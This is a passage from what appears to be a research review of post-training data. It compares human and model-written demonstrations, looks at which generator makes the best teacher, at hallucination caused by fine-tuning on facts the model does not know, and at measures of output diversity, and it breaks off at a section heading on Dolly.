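The chip company AMD published a comparable open recipe in September 2026 in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). The model has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion for each token. Its final version averaged 73.2 on tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat, compared with 72.0 for Olmo 3 Think 7B.

Liu and colleagues used feedback from the model's results to choose demonstrations that targeted its weaknesses. They then applied delta learning, as in Olmo 3, and reinforcement learning on instruction following. The last stage was on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates the answers and several stronger teacher models supply the training signal, so the distinction between human and model demonstrations no longer applies.

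The SFT stage still depends on demonstrations. AMD released the base model, data mixtures and training code, so other researchers could run the experiment missing from Tülu 3. They could remove the human-written answers from a current mixture or, if it has none, add some.

### Human prompts with model answers

The growth of WildChat in these recipes suggests that developers value human-written prompts more than human-written answers. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human prompts still help when a model writes every answer.

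The researchers took the opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Removing toxic conversations and duplicates left 453,889 prompts. Llama 3.1 405B answered them all, and Gemma 2 27B separately wrote a second set of answers. The researchers compared the results with Magpie, a family of fully synthetic datasets. Magpie's creators gave a chat model only the template text that comes before a user's message, and the model filled in a plausible request and then answered it.

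GPT-4 scored the trained student models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. GPT-4 hadn't written the training answers for either side, which reduces the risk that it favored text resembling its own.

| Student | Magpie, answers by Llama 3.1 70B | Human prompts, answers by Llama 3.1 405B | Human prompts, answers by Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.40 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
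| Gemma 2 9B | 6.47 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.61 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.85 | 6.49 | 5.44 |

With Llama 405B's answers, the human prompts gave better results than Magpie's data on three of the four student models. On the fourth, OLMo 2, they averaged 0.36 points lower, which Ma and colleagues describe as comparable. The OLMo 2 model trained on human prompts scored higher than the one trained on Magpie on the first turn of the conversations (7.50 against 7.16) but much lower on the second (5.39 against 6.50). The format of the data may explain the lower second-turn score, because Magpie's data contains conversations of several turns, while Ma and colleagues used single questions and answers.

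These comparisons also use generators of different sizes, 405B and 70B. Ma and colleagues removed that difference for Llama 3.1 8B by matching both the generator and the number of examples. With 49,052 examples from Llama 405B, human prompts scored 6.20 and Magpie's scored 5.61. With 200,000 from Gemma, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. Ma and colleagues conclude that the gap comes solely from the prompts. This is slightly overstated, because they matched the sizes by keeping the answers a model had rated highest out of about 453,000, and a larger pool gives more to choose from. The reported error margins come from sampling five answers per question, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

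Real users' prompts also have faults. The Olmo 3 developers reduced the share of WildChat prompts that were only greetings or that asked for images, which their model could not produce. They judged that the model behaved better as a result. They also limited WildChat to 35% of the prompts in their preference data.

Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers originally recorded in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but not on human-written answers. The recorded answers came from 25 models available in 2023, including versions of GPT and Claude. Even when trained on only the best recorded answer to each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15, compared with 6.82 when trained on Llama 405B's answers. Replacing old model answers with new ones therefore raised the score by about 2.7 points, roughly four times the gain from replacing synthetic prompts with human ones.

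## How results depend on the model that writes the answers

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a student model improved when it was trained on answers from Llama 3.1 405B instead of 2023 chatbots, which suggests that better models write better training data. In early work, chat scores also rose as the generator changed from GPT-3 to text-davinci-003 and then to GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) found a similar pattern for step-by-step reasoning, using several versions of GPT-3 to train a student with 6.7 billion parameters. Since 2024, however, researchers have found many cases where a stronger generator produced a weaker student.

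### Twenty generators and five small students

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested 20 generators in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. In the main experiment, 19 open models answered the same 100,000 prompts from Magpie, the fully synthetic collection. The researchers then trained five base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers. Their overall score is the average of the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the ordinary win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. GPT models judged the responses on both benchmarks.

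The table averages their published scores over the five students.

| Generator family | Smallest | Middle sizes | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 3.8B: 4.9 | 7B: 5.1 | 14B: 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 9.3 | 9B: 11.4 | 27B: 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 5.3 | 70B: 6.6 | 405B: 6.5 |
| Qwen2 | 1.5B: 1.6 | 7B: 6.6 | 72B: 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 9.0 | 7B: 9.7, 14B: 9.0, 32B: 9.2 | 72B: 12.2 |

In four of the five families, a middle-sized generator beat the largest one. Xu and colleagues call this the larger models' paradox. The Llama 3.1 difference is too small to be strong evidence, since one student's score ranged from 12.5 to 13.4 when they trained it on four different samples of the prompts. In the fifth family, Qwen2.5, the largest model was clearly the best generator, although the 7B model did slightly better than the 14B and 32B ones.

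The generator's family mattered more than its size. Students trained on answers from the 2B Gemma model did better than those trained on answers from a Llama model 200 times as large. Choosing among one generator's answers mattered less than choosing the generator. When Gemma 2 9B wrote five answers to each prompt, a 4B student scored 13.9 when trained on the best of the five and 12.0 when trained on the worst. The same student's scores ranged from 1.5 to 15.0 across the 19 generators.

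Students also tended to do well with generators from their own family, which fits the familiarity hypothesis. The Qwen2.5 3B base model scored 19.8 when trained on answers from its own chat version and 18.8 when trained on answers from the 72B model. Developers training a new assistant can't make much use of this, because its chat version doesn't exist yet.

The paradox held only partly with a larger student, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 70B was still a better generator than Llama 405B (17.9 against 16.3), but Gemma 27B was now slightly better than Gemma 9B (25.0 against 24.0). Qwen2.5 72B was much better than all four, at 31.0.

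### Why GPT-4 came last

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 separately, on 100,000 human-written and model-written prompts from sources such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The student was Llama-3.1-Minitron, a 4B model. The table shows five of the seven generators.

| Generator | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | Arena-Hard | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.63 | 5.70 | 4.8 | 5.72 |
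| Llama 3 70B | 10.55 | 10.68 | 6.7 | 8.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.50 | 14.33 | 10.6 | 12.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.09 | 13.70 | 13.7 | 14.90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.20 | 21.01 | 13.1 | 16.15 |

One suggested explanation for the low score of the student trained on GPT-4's answers is that those answers were shorter than the open models', and the judges prefer long ones. Length can explain only part of the gap, since controlling for it raised that student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by less than a point and left it in last place. A preference among GPT judges for writing like their own can't explain the gap, because it should favour a student that writes like GPT-4.

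Layout may have contributed to the result, however, and Arena-Hard's win rate did not control for length. GPT-4 may also have been an older model than its rivals, since its family dates from March 2023 and the open generators came out between April and September 2024. The result is good evidence that GPT-4's usual answers were poor training data for these two tests, but weak evidence that the answers themselves were worse, because no people compared the student models. Asking GPT-4 to write at the same length as Gemma would have been a useful control.

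### Compatibility-adjusted reward

Training a student on every generator's answers takes a lot of compute, so Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict the ranking. One candidate was a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. But its scores rose with generator size in most families, so it could not predict the paradox. Another was the student's loss on the answers before training, which measures how familiar they are. A generator that gave simple, poor answers to everything could rank first on that measure alone.

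They combined the two by borrowing an idea from finance, where investors weigh an expected return against its risk. The return is the average reward $r$ of a generator's answers, and the risk is their average loss $L$ under the untrained student. The compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR) is

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss counts. If $\beta$ is zero, CAR is just the reward. The researchers used $\beta = 3$. Here is an invented example with three generators:

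| Generator | Reward | Loss | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 10 | 0.8 | 10 / 3.4 = 2.94 |
| Middle-sized model | 9 | 0.6 | 9 / 2.8 = 3.21 |
| Model that gives one-line replies | 3 | 0.3 | 3 / 1.9 = 1.58 |

The middle-sized model's answers rank first because they are nearly as good as the large model's and easier for the student to predict. The one-line replies are the easiest to predict but rank last because their reward is low.

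The loss term added little. Xu and colleagues compared predicted and actual rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly. Over the five students, the correlation averaged 0.889 for CAR and 0.871 for the reward alone. The choice of reward model mattered much more, since two other reward models averaged only 0.566 and 0.804 on their own. Using the 0.804 model in CAR lowered the average slightly, to 0.798.

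The formula also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, which determine only the differences between scores. Subtracting 5 from every reward in the example preserves those differences but changes the large model's CAR to 1.47 and the middle-sized model's to 1.43, reversing their order.

Ren and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues tested CAR on only two sets of instructions, and that tuning $\beta$ on so little data risks overfitting. In Ren and colleagues' own experiments, the need for such a measure varied by task. On API-Bank, a test of using software tools, a Qwen2.5 student scored 45.7% after training on Claude's direct answers and 33.9% after training on GPT-4o answers written with a different prompt. On GSM8K, the best and worst ways of generating answers were less than two points apart. The choice mattered little wherever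 increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples improved accuracy by less than 2%, so a developer could check for that improvement before comparing ways of generating answers.

### Generators for reasoning models

Researchers who train reasoning models usually call the generator the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. The size of the student seems to affect which teacher works best. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. It compared solutions from a small and a large chat model, and separately compared short reasoning from a chat model with long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the Qwen2.5 students.

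| Student | 3B generator | 72B generator | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The smallest student models did better with the small generator and short reasoning, and the largest did better with the large generator and long reasoning. Some of the gaps are tiny, and one of the five tests, AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.7 points. The effect of size may also partly reflect knowledge, because a 1.5B student that specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long reasoning than a general one. Mixing the two kinds of reasoning also helped the 3B student, which scored 45.9 when a fifth of its examples had long reasoning and the rest had short.

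Even for larger students, the strongest reasoning model is often not the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an open project on training data for reasoning, compared three generators by training a 7B Qwen2.5 student on 31,600 examples from each. DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest generator overall and beat QwQ-32B by 23 points on JEEBench, a test based on an Indian entrance exam. But students trained on QwQ's answers averaged 44.2 across eight tests, whether the training questions were code or mathematics, while R1's students averaged 42.3 with code questions and 41.6 with mathematics questions. When trained on mathematics questions, QwQ's student scored 6.8 points higher than R1's on mathematics tests but 4 points lower on code tests.

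QwQ and the student are both Qwen models, which may have helped. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, included a student from another family. They had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, trained five base models on each set of solutions, and averaged three runs. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for six of the reasoning models and three of the students.

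| Generator | Generator's own score | Qwen3 14B student | Llama 3.1 8B student | Qwen2.5 3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |

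The Llama student did as well when trained on answers from a 4B generator as on answers from the 671B R1, so a shared model family can't be the whole explanation. Across all 11 generators, students' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.01 with the generator's size and 0.23 with the generator's own score. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the worst generators for every student, although it solved more of the test problems than QwQ.

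Agents show a similar pattern. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 records of each generator carrying out computer tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the generators on the benchmarks but was the weakest teacher, and GLM 4.7 was the best teacher. One possible reason is that OpenAI's models don't reveal their full reasoning, so the records may show what the generator did but not why.

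A newer generator can also be worse at the task itself. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed fewer tasks than the older Gemini 3 Pro on four of six websites. On a map site, it completed 45.4% of tasks, compared with 78.0% for the older model. These are success rates for the generators, not for the models trained on their output, but a generator that fails more often supplies fewer usable examples.

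### Predicting the best teacher

Yang and colleagues found that low perplexity was a poor guide to choosing a teacher. The text that their students found most predictable often taught them little, and the least predictable text also worked badly. Their alternative, the rank-surprisal ratio, uses two measurements for each token. Surprisal is the token's loss, $-\log p$. Rank is the token's place when the student sorts every possible next token from most to least probable. For a whole solution,

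$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k, 100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}_k}$$

and a lower value is better. Suppose a student gives a token a probability of 2%, so that its surprisal is 3.9. If the token is the student's third choice, the ratio is about 0.8, and if it is the thirtieth, the ratio is about 7.7. A token with a probability of 90% has a rank of 1 but a surprisal of only 0.1, which gives a ratio of about 9.5. The measure therefore favours text that the student would rarely write but that is still among its leading options.

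The ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. The researchers also used it to pick teachers from a pool of six, based on 200 solutions from each. Students trained on the first and second choices averaged 48.3, compared with 48.7 for the best possible choices and 45.7 for the largest models. The correlation fell to 0.70 when the researchers capped the rank at 50 instead of 100. All of these results are for mathematics.

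Another rule needs less computation because it uses only the start of each answer, where reasoning models usually restate the problem. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose the teacher whose opening tokens have the lowest average loss under the student. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding about low perplexity, although that finding was based on whole solutions. The loss on the opening may reflect how well the teacher's style matches the student's, before the difficulty of the mathematics affects it.

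*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes the choice of teacher as an open problem and tests individual solutions instead. It gives the student the first part of a correct solution and measures how often the student can finish it. This could identify a good teacher's unsuitable solutions, which an average over the whole dataset would hide.

### Where human answers rank

None of these comparisons includes human-written answers. Xu and colleagues used some human-written prompts, but models wrote all the answers, so their ranking can't show which models are good enough to replace people.

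Du and colleagues come closest, because they compared human solutions with those of both an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model. On single attempts, the human solutions produced the least accurate students, and the reasoning model's solutions produced by far the most accurate. The researchers also scored each student's most common answer over its 64 attempts. There, the first human version was about level with the chat model's solutions, at 15.2% and 14.8%, while the reasoning model's solutions gave 33.6%. The chat model had the advantage of about 50 times as many examples.

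The generator does not need to be very strong for short mathematics solutions, since Mistral-7B learned more from its own correct attempts at algebra than from the human solutions. Untuned GPT-3 was clearly too weak in Honovich and colleagues' small test.

Open-ended chat has no comparable reference point. Researchers could create one by having Xu and colleagues' generators answer the prompts in Open Assistant and No Robots, then training one student on each generator's answers and one on the original human answers. People would need to judge the results. Any single comparison between human and synthetic chat data depends heavily on the generator. A 4B student's scores differed by a factor of ten between the weakest and strongest of the 19 open generators, so human answers could easily beat one and lose to the other.

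## Factual accuracy and invented facts

Researchers worry that demonstrations can harm a student model's factual accuracy in two ways. A student trained on a stronger model's answers may copy their confident style without the knowledge behind it. An expert's answers may include facts the student never learned in pretraining, so training on them teaches the student to assert things it does not know. Both problems come from a gap in knowledge between the author and the student, so they can arise with either human or synthetic data.

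### Copying ChatGPT's style

By May 2023, several groups had reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, much of it from ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

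The researchers also tested the students on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad conversations changed the student's style much more than its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the student 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. Asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one student followed ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content wrong. Crowd workers without expertise can easily miss such errors.

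The model may have lost less knowledge than the drop suggests, because chatty replies score lower on Natural Questions, as they do on TydiQA. The 6,000 short questions probably helped mainly by teaching the model to answer briefly, since they could cover only a small part of the facts tested.

Gudibande and colleagues did not train any student models on human answers. One of their sources, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, has answers from people and from ChatGPT to the same questions, but they used only ChatGPT's. Training a second student on the human answers would have shown whether synthetic data was the problem. Like LIMA's developers, they argue that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, which uses perhaps a thousand times as much data as fine-tuning. If they are right, human answers would also have added little knowledge, which suggests that synthetic data was not the problem.

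### What later distillation changed

Wang and colleagues partly disagreed a month later. They too found that student models stayed well behind the best commercial models, but argued that imitation data can bring large improvements if it covers a wide range of skills. In their study, training on ShareGPT raised the 13B model's score on MMLU, their measure of factual knowledge, by seven points. At 65B, the gain was only 2.6 points. Gudibande and colleagues saw no improvement on the same test, possibly because they used different prompts. They showed the model five worked examples before each question, while Wang and colleagues showed none, so some of the seven points may come from learning the multiple-choice format.

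Later work on reasoning, including the experiments with long reasoning traces, has overturned the broad version of the "false promise" claim. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this kind of distillation highly effective.

Factual recall has not improved in the same way. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared five distilled reasoning models with the models they started from, on two sets of factual questions. Average accuracy fell in all five, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points, with the largest drop in Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.2% to 25.6%. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found more invented facts in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 than in ordinary chat models of the same size. Reasoning data concentrates on mathematics, logic and code, so these results show that distillation can damage recall as a side effect, but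 they don't test the effect of data generated to teach facts.

Models that went through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning scored higher than their non-reasoning counterparts in Yao and colleagues' tests. But one of the four comparisons tested Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched on and off, so it provides little evidence about training.

The effect of imitation on factual recall also depends on the stage of training. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) studied a closer form of imitation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Moderate distillation during pretraining improved both reasoning and recall. In mid-training, when the student already had substantial knowledge, distillation still improved reasoning, but no setting produced better recall than ordinary training.

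### How a true answer can teach guessing

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) includes two questions that illustrate the opposite worry. Google's PaLM 2-S reliably answers "Who founded Science of Mind?" correctly, with Ernest Holmes. It never answers "Where is Benedict located?" correctly, giving places such as Louisiana or New Mexico instead of Hubbard County. Suppose an expert answers both questions correctly and a student model trains on the answers. The probabilities that follow are invented.

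For the known fact, training might raise the student's probability of giving the right answer from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.05.

For the unknown fact, suppose the student starts with a 60% probability of answering "I don't know" and divides the other 40% equally among 400 counties. Hubbard County gets 0.1%, so the loss is ln 1,000, or 6.9. Memorising where Benedict is would lower the loss, but so would dropping "I don't know" and dividing 100% among the 400 counties. Each county then gets 0.25%, and the loss falls to ln 400, or 6.0, although the student has learned nothing about Benedict. It now names a county every time, and if it does the same for other obscure towns, it will nearly always be wrong.

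If the training answer had been "I don't know", the student could have lowered its loss by saying so more often.

Checking the dataset for errors would not reveal this problem, because the expert's answer was true. It would reveal a weak generator's false claim that Benedict is in Louisiana. A strong generator that correctly named Hubbard County would have the same effect on the student as the expert.

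### Experiments with known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the mechanism on short factual questions. They sampled 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S and called a fact unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on test questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same interval.

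A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned. Learning unknown examples equal to a tenth of the dataset lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points, while learning the same number of known examples raises it by about 0.7.

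Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time produced higher accuracy than training on facts it always got right (43.6% compared with 40.5%).

Gekhman and colleagues also took a dataset of half known and half unknown questions and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". When training stopped at the best point, the model trained on this data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with training on the original answers, the share of all test questions answered correctly fell from 43% to 36%, but the share answered wrongly fell from 57% to 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

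In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model responds to unfamiliar questions with a learned "blind guess", the response that would have worked best on average for the unfamiliar examples in its training data. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on multiple-choice questions, choosing the unfamiliar ones so that the right answer was always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's guesses moved towards an even split between B and C.

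They then used "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. The student gave this answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions instead, the student gave the answer equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The refusals in a dataset therefore need to be on questions that the particular student can't answer, and a writer who has never tested the student can't know which those are.

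Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A right answer earned a reward of 2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The model learned to guess when abstaining also earned −3, and to abstain when abstaining earned 0.

### Human answers against the model's own

If unknown facts cause the damage, a model should stay more accurate when it trains on its own answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-2 70B and 3,200 Open Assistant prompts. One version of the model trained on the volunteers' best answers, another on answers that the base model wrote after seeing five human examples, and a third on the base model's answers for factual prompts and human answers for the rest. Each version then wrote 183 short biographies, and an automatic checker compared their claims with outside evidence.

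| Training answers | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Average share correct (%) | AlpacaEval win rate against the human-data student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model, with examples) | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 | – |
| Human | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 | 50.0 |
| The model's own | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Own for factual prompts, human for the rest | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 | 51.2 |

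Training on human answers added about six correct claims and thirteen wrong ones to each biography, compared with the base model. Some of the added errors therefore came from learning to write longer answers. Training on the model's own answers harmed accuracy less, but the training sets also differed in size, because the model wrote ten answers to each prompt and the volunteers wrote one. On one of two further factual tests, the model trained on human answers scored slightly higher (54.4% against 53.3%).

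In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues found that more accurate training answers did not make the student more accurate. They let Llama-2 7B look up information while writing biographies, which raised the share of correct claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. A student trained on these biographies scored 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for one trained on biographies written from memory. The gap is small, but it grew when they used the looked-up biographies as the preferred answers in preference training, which produced a student that scored 23.5%.

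A follow-up on newer models supports the mechanism but not this remedy. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 3,468 human answers from Open Assistant. They had GPT-5 mini split the answers into claims and write five questions about each factual claim. They counted a claim as known if the base model answered its questions consistently enough. About a fifth of the factual claims in the human answers were unknown by this test. The table shows the share of claims that outside evidence supported, leaving out refusals.

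| Training answers | 500 varied topics (%) | 500 biographies (%) | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.6 | 36.0 | 4 |
| FLAME's mixture of own and human | 73.0 | 34.0 | 6 |
| The same, with unsupported claims removed | 79.2 | 37.8 | 14 |
| Human, with unknown claims removed | 84.2 | 56.2 | 252 |

FLAME's method did no better than the human answers here. A 4B model's own answers probably contain more mistakes than a 70B model's, and removing unsupported claims helped. So errors in the training answers matter, as do errors that training induces.

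Removing unknown claims from the human answers worked best, but the student then refused to write half the biographies and gave only half as many correct claims in total. It mostly refused to write about people about whom the ordinary student invented facts, so part of the higher percentage comes from skipping hard cases. It also refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

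Becker and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, changing the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. When trained on only known claims, the student got 51.8% of its biographical claims right and refused to answer about 214 people. With only unknown claims, it got 39.1% right and refused to answer about 4 people. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, because the same number of training refusals had far less effect when the other answers contained unknown claims. A half-and-half mixture did about as badly as the all-unknown set, with 39.5% of claims correct, so the harm did not grow steadily with the share of unknown claims the way it had for Gekhman and colleagues.

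Switching to mostly synthetic data did not solve the problem either. Qwen3 4B got 34.4% of its biographical claims right when trained on the much larger Tülu 3 mixture, slightly less than when trained on the 3,468 human answers.

A model can also learn false claims from its own writing. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked false statements that six models made while reasoning to correct answers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the whole response, the models picked those statements in multiple-choice questions 4.83 percentage points more often, compared with a rise of 0.17 points for false statements that earned no reward. The models learned even the claims they had gone on to retract. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers, filtered only by the final result, could plausibly have the same effect, but this experiment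 did not test it.

### Guessing or forgetting

Learning new facts may cause errors by disturbing old ones, rather than by teaching the student to guess, as the toy example assumes. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 and again found that learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on known ones, by about 15 points. They then taught the model invented facts about places that had either realistic names or random codes for names. Forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts when the names were realistic, but there was almost none with random codes, even with a million facts. A general habit of guessing should have done equal damage in both cases, so the researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

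This does not rule out learned guessing, because the same model can both forget facts and learn to guess. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts the model used to know, while Kang and colleagues measured a model's responses to questions it could never answer.

Forgetting can be reduced without changing the training answers. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the output probabilities of an earlier version of the model. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Synthetic answers can evidently cause forgetting too. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, and the penalty reduced that drop to 1.7 points.

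*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found a marked increase in invented facts when all the training data about one type of knowledge was new to the model, even if there was little of it. A specialist dataset on an obscure subject could fit that description.

### When each worry applies

When a weak model generates training data, the main danger is false answers. In the first Tülu study, training on Self-Instruct data, whose answers were often wrong, lowered the 13B model's MMLU score from 42.3 to 30.4. Fact-checking can catch such errors in both human-written and synthetic data.

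Strong generators and human experts give true answers more often, but more of those answers may rely on facts the student model doesn't know. The risk of invented facts is greatest for small students, obscure subjects and long training runs. The student also copies the style of the demonstrations, which makes its mistakes harder for non-experts to notice. None of these studies compares experts with a strong generator on the same factual prompts, so there is no good evidence that either is safer.

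If the student already knows the facts, neither worry matters much, and developers can choose the author based on other factors, such as cost or clarity. If it doesn't, the best training answer depends on whether the student may abstain. If it may, "I don't know" is a useful answer to questions it can't answer, though training on it will also cause some unnecessary refusals. If the student has to answer, developers can remove the unknown claims, stop training early, or let it look facts up when it is in use.

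## Diversity of the trained model's output

Accuracy tests score one answer at a time, so they don't measure how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. This variety matters to someone who wants ten story ideas, and in mathematics, where developers often sample several solutions and take the most common result. Training on model-generated answers could narrow a student model's output, because a generator favours its most probable phrasing while a group of people write in many different ways.

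### Measuring diversity

Lexical diversity is variety of words and phrases. The simplest measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a text by the total number of such sequences. Self-BLEU instead compares each text in a collection with the others. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in reference texts. Take three invented answers:

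- boil the egg for seven minutes
- boil the egg for ten minutes
- steam it instead

The first answer shares five of its six words with the others, three of its five two-word sequences, and two of its four three-word sequences. These fractions average 0.64. The second answer also scores 0.64 and the third scores 0, so the Self-BLEU of the set is their average, 0.43. Researchers often report 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU), here 57, so that a higher number means more diversity.

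Semantic diversity is variety of meaning. Changing "boil the egg" to "cook it in hot water" would lower Self-BLEU without changing the advice. To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For $n$ texts with vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the usual measure is the average distance between pairs:

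$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If the answers fall into two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between them, the score is 2.

Distributional diversity is the range of text to which a model assigns a reasonably high probability. Researchers estimate it with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. They compute the perplexity of the student's answers under the untuned model, and of human text under the student. Neither measures only variety, since nonsense also has a high perplexity.

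A diversity measurement depends as much on which texts are compared as on the formula used. Answers to different prompts vary partly because the prompts differ, so measuring the model's own variation requires sampling several answers to the same prompt.

### Dolly's questions answered by people, one model or several

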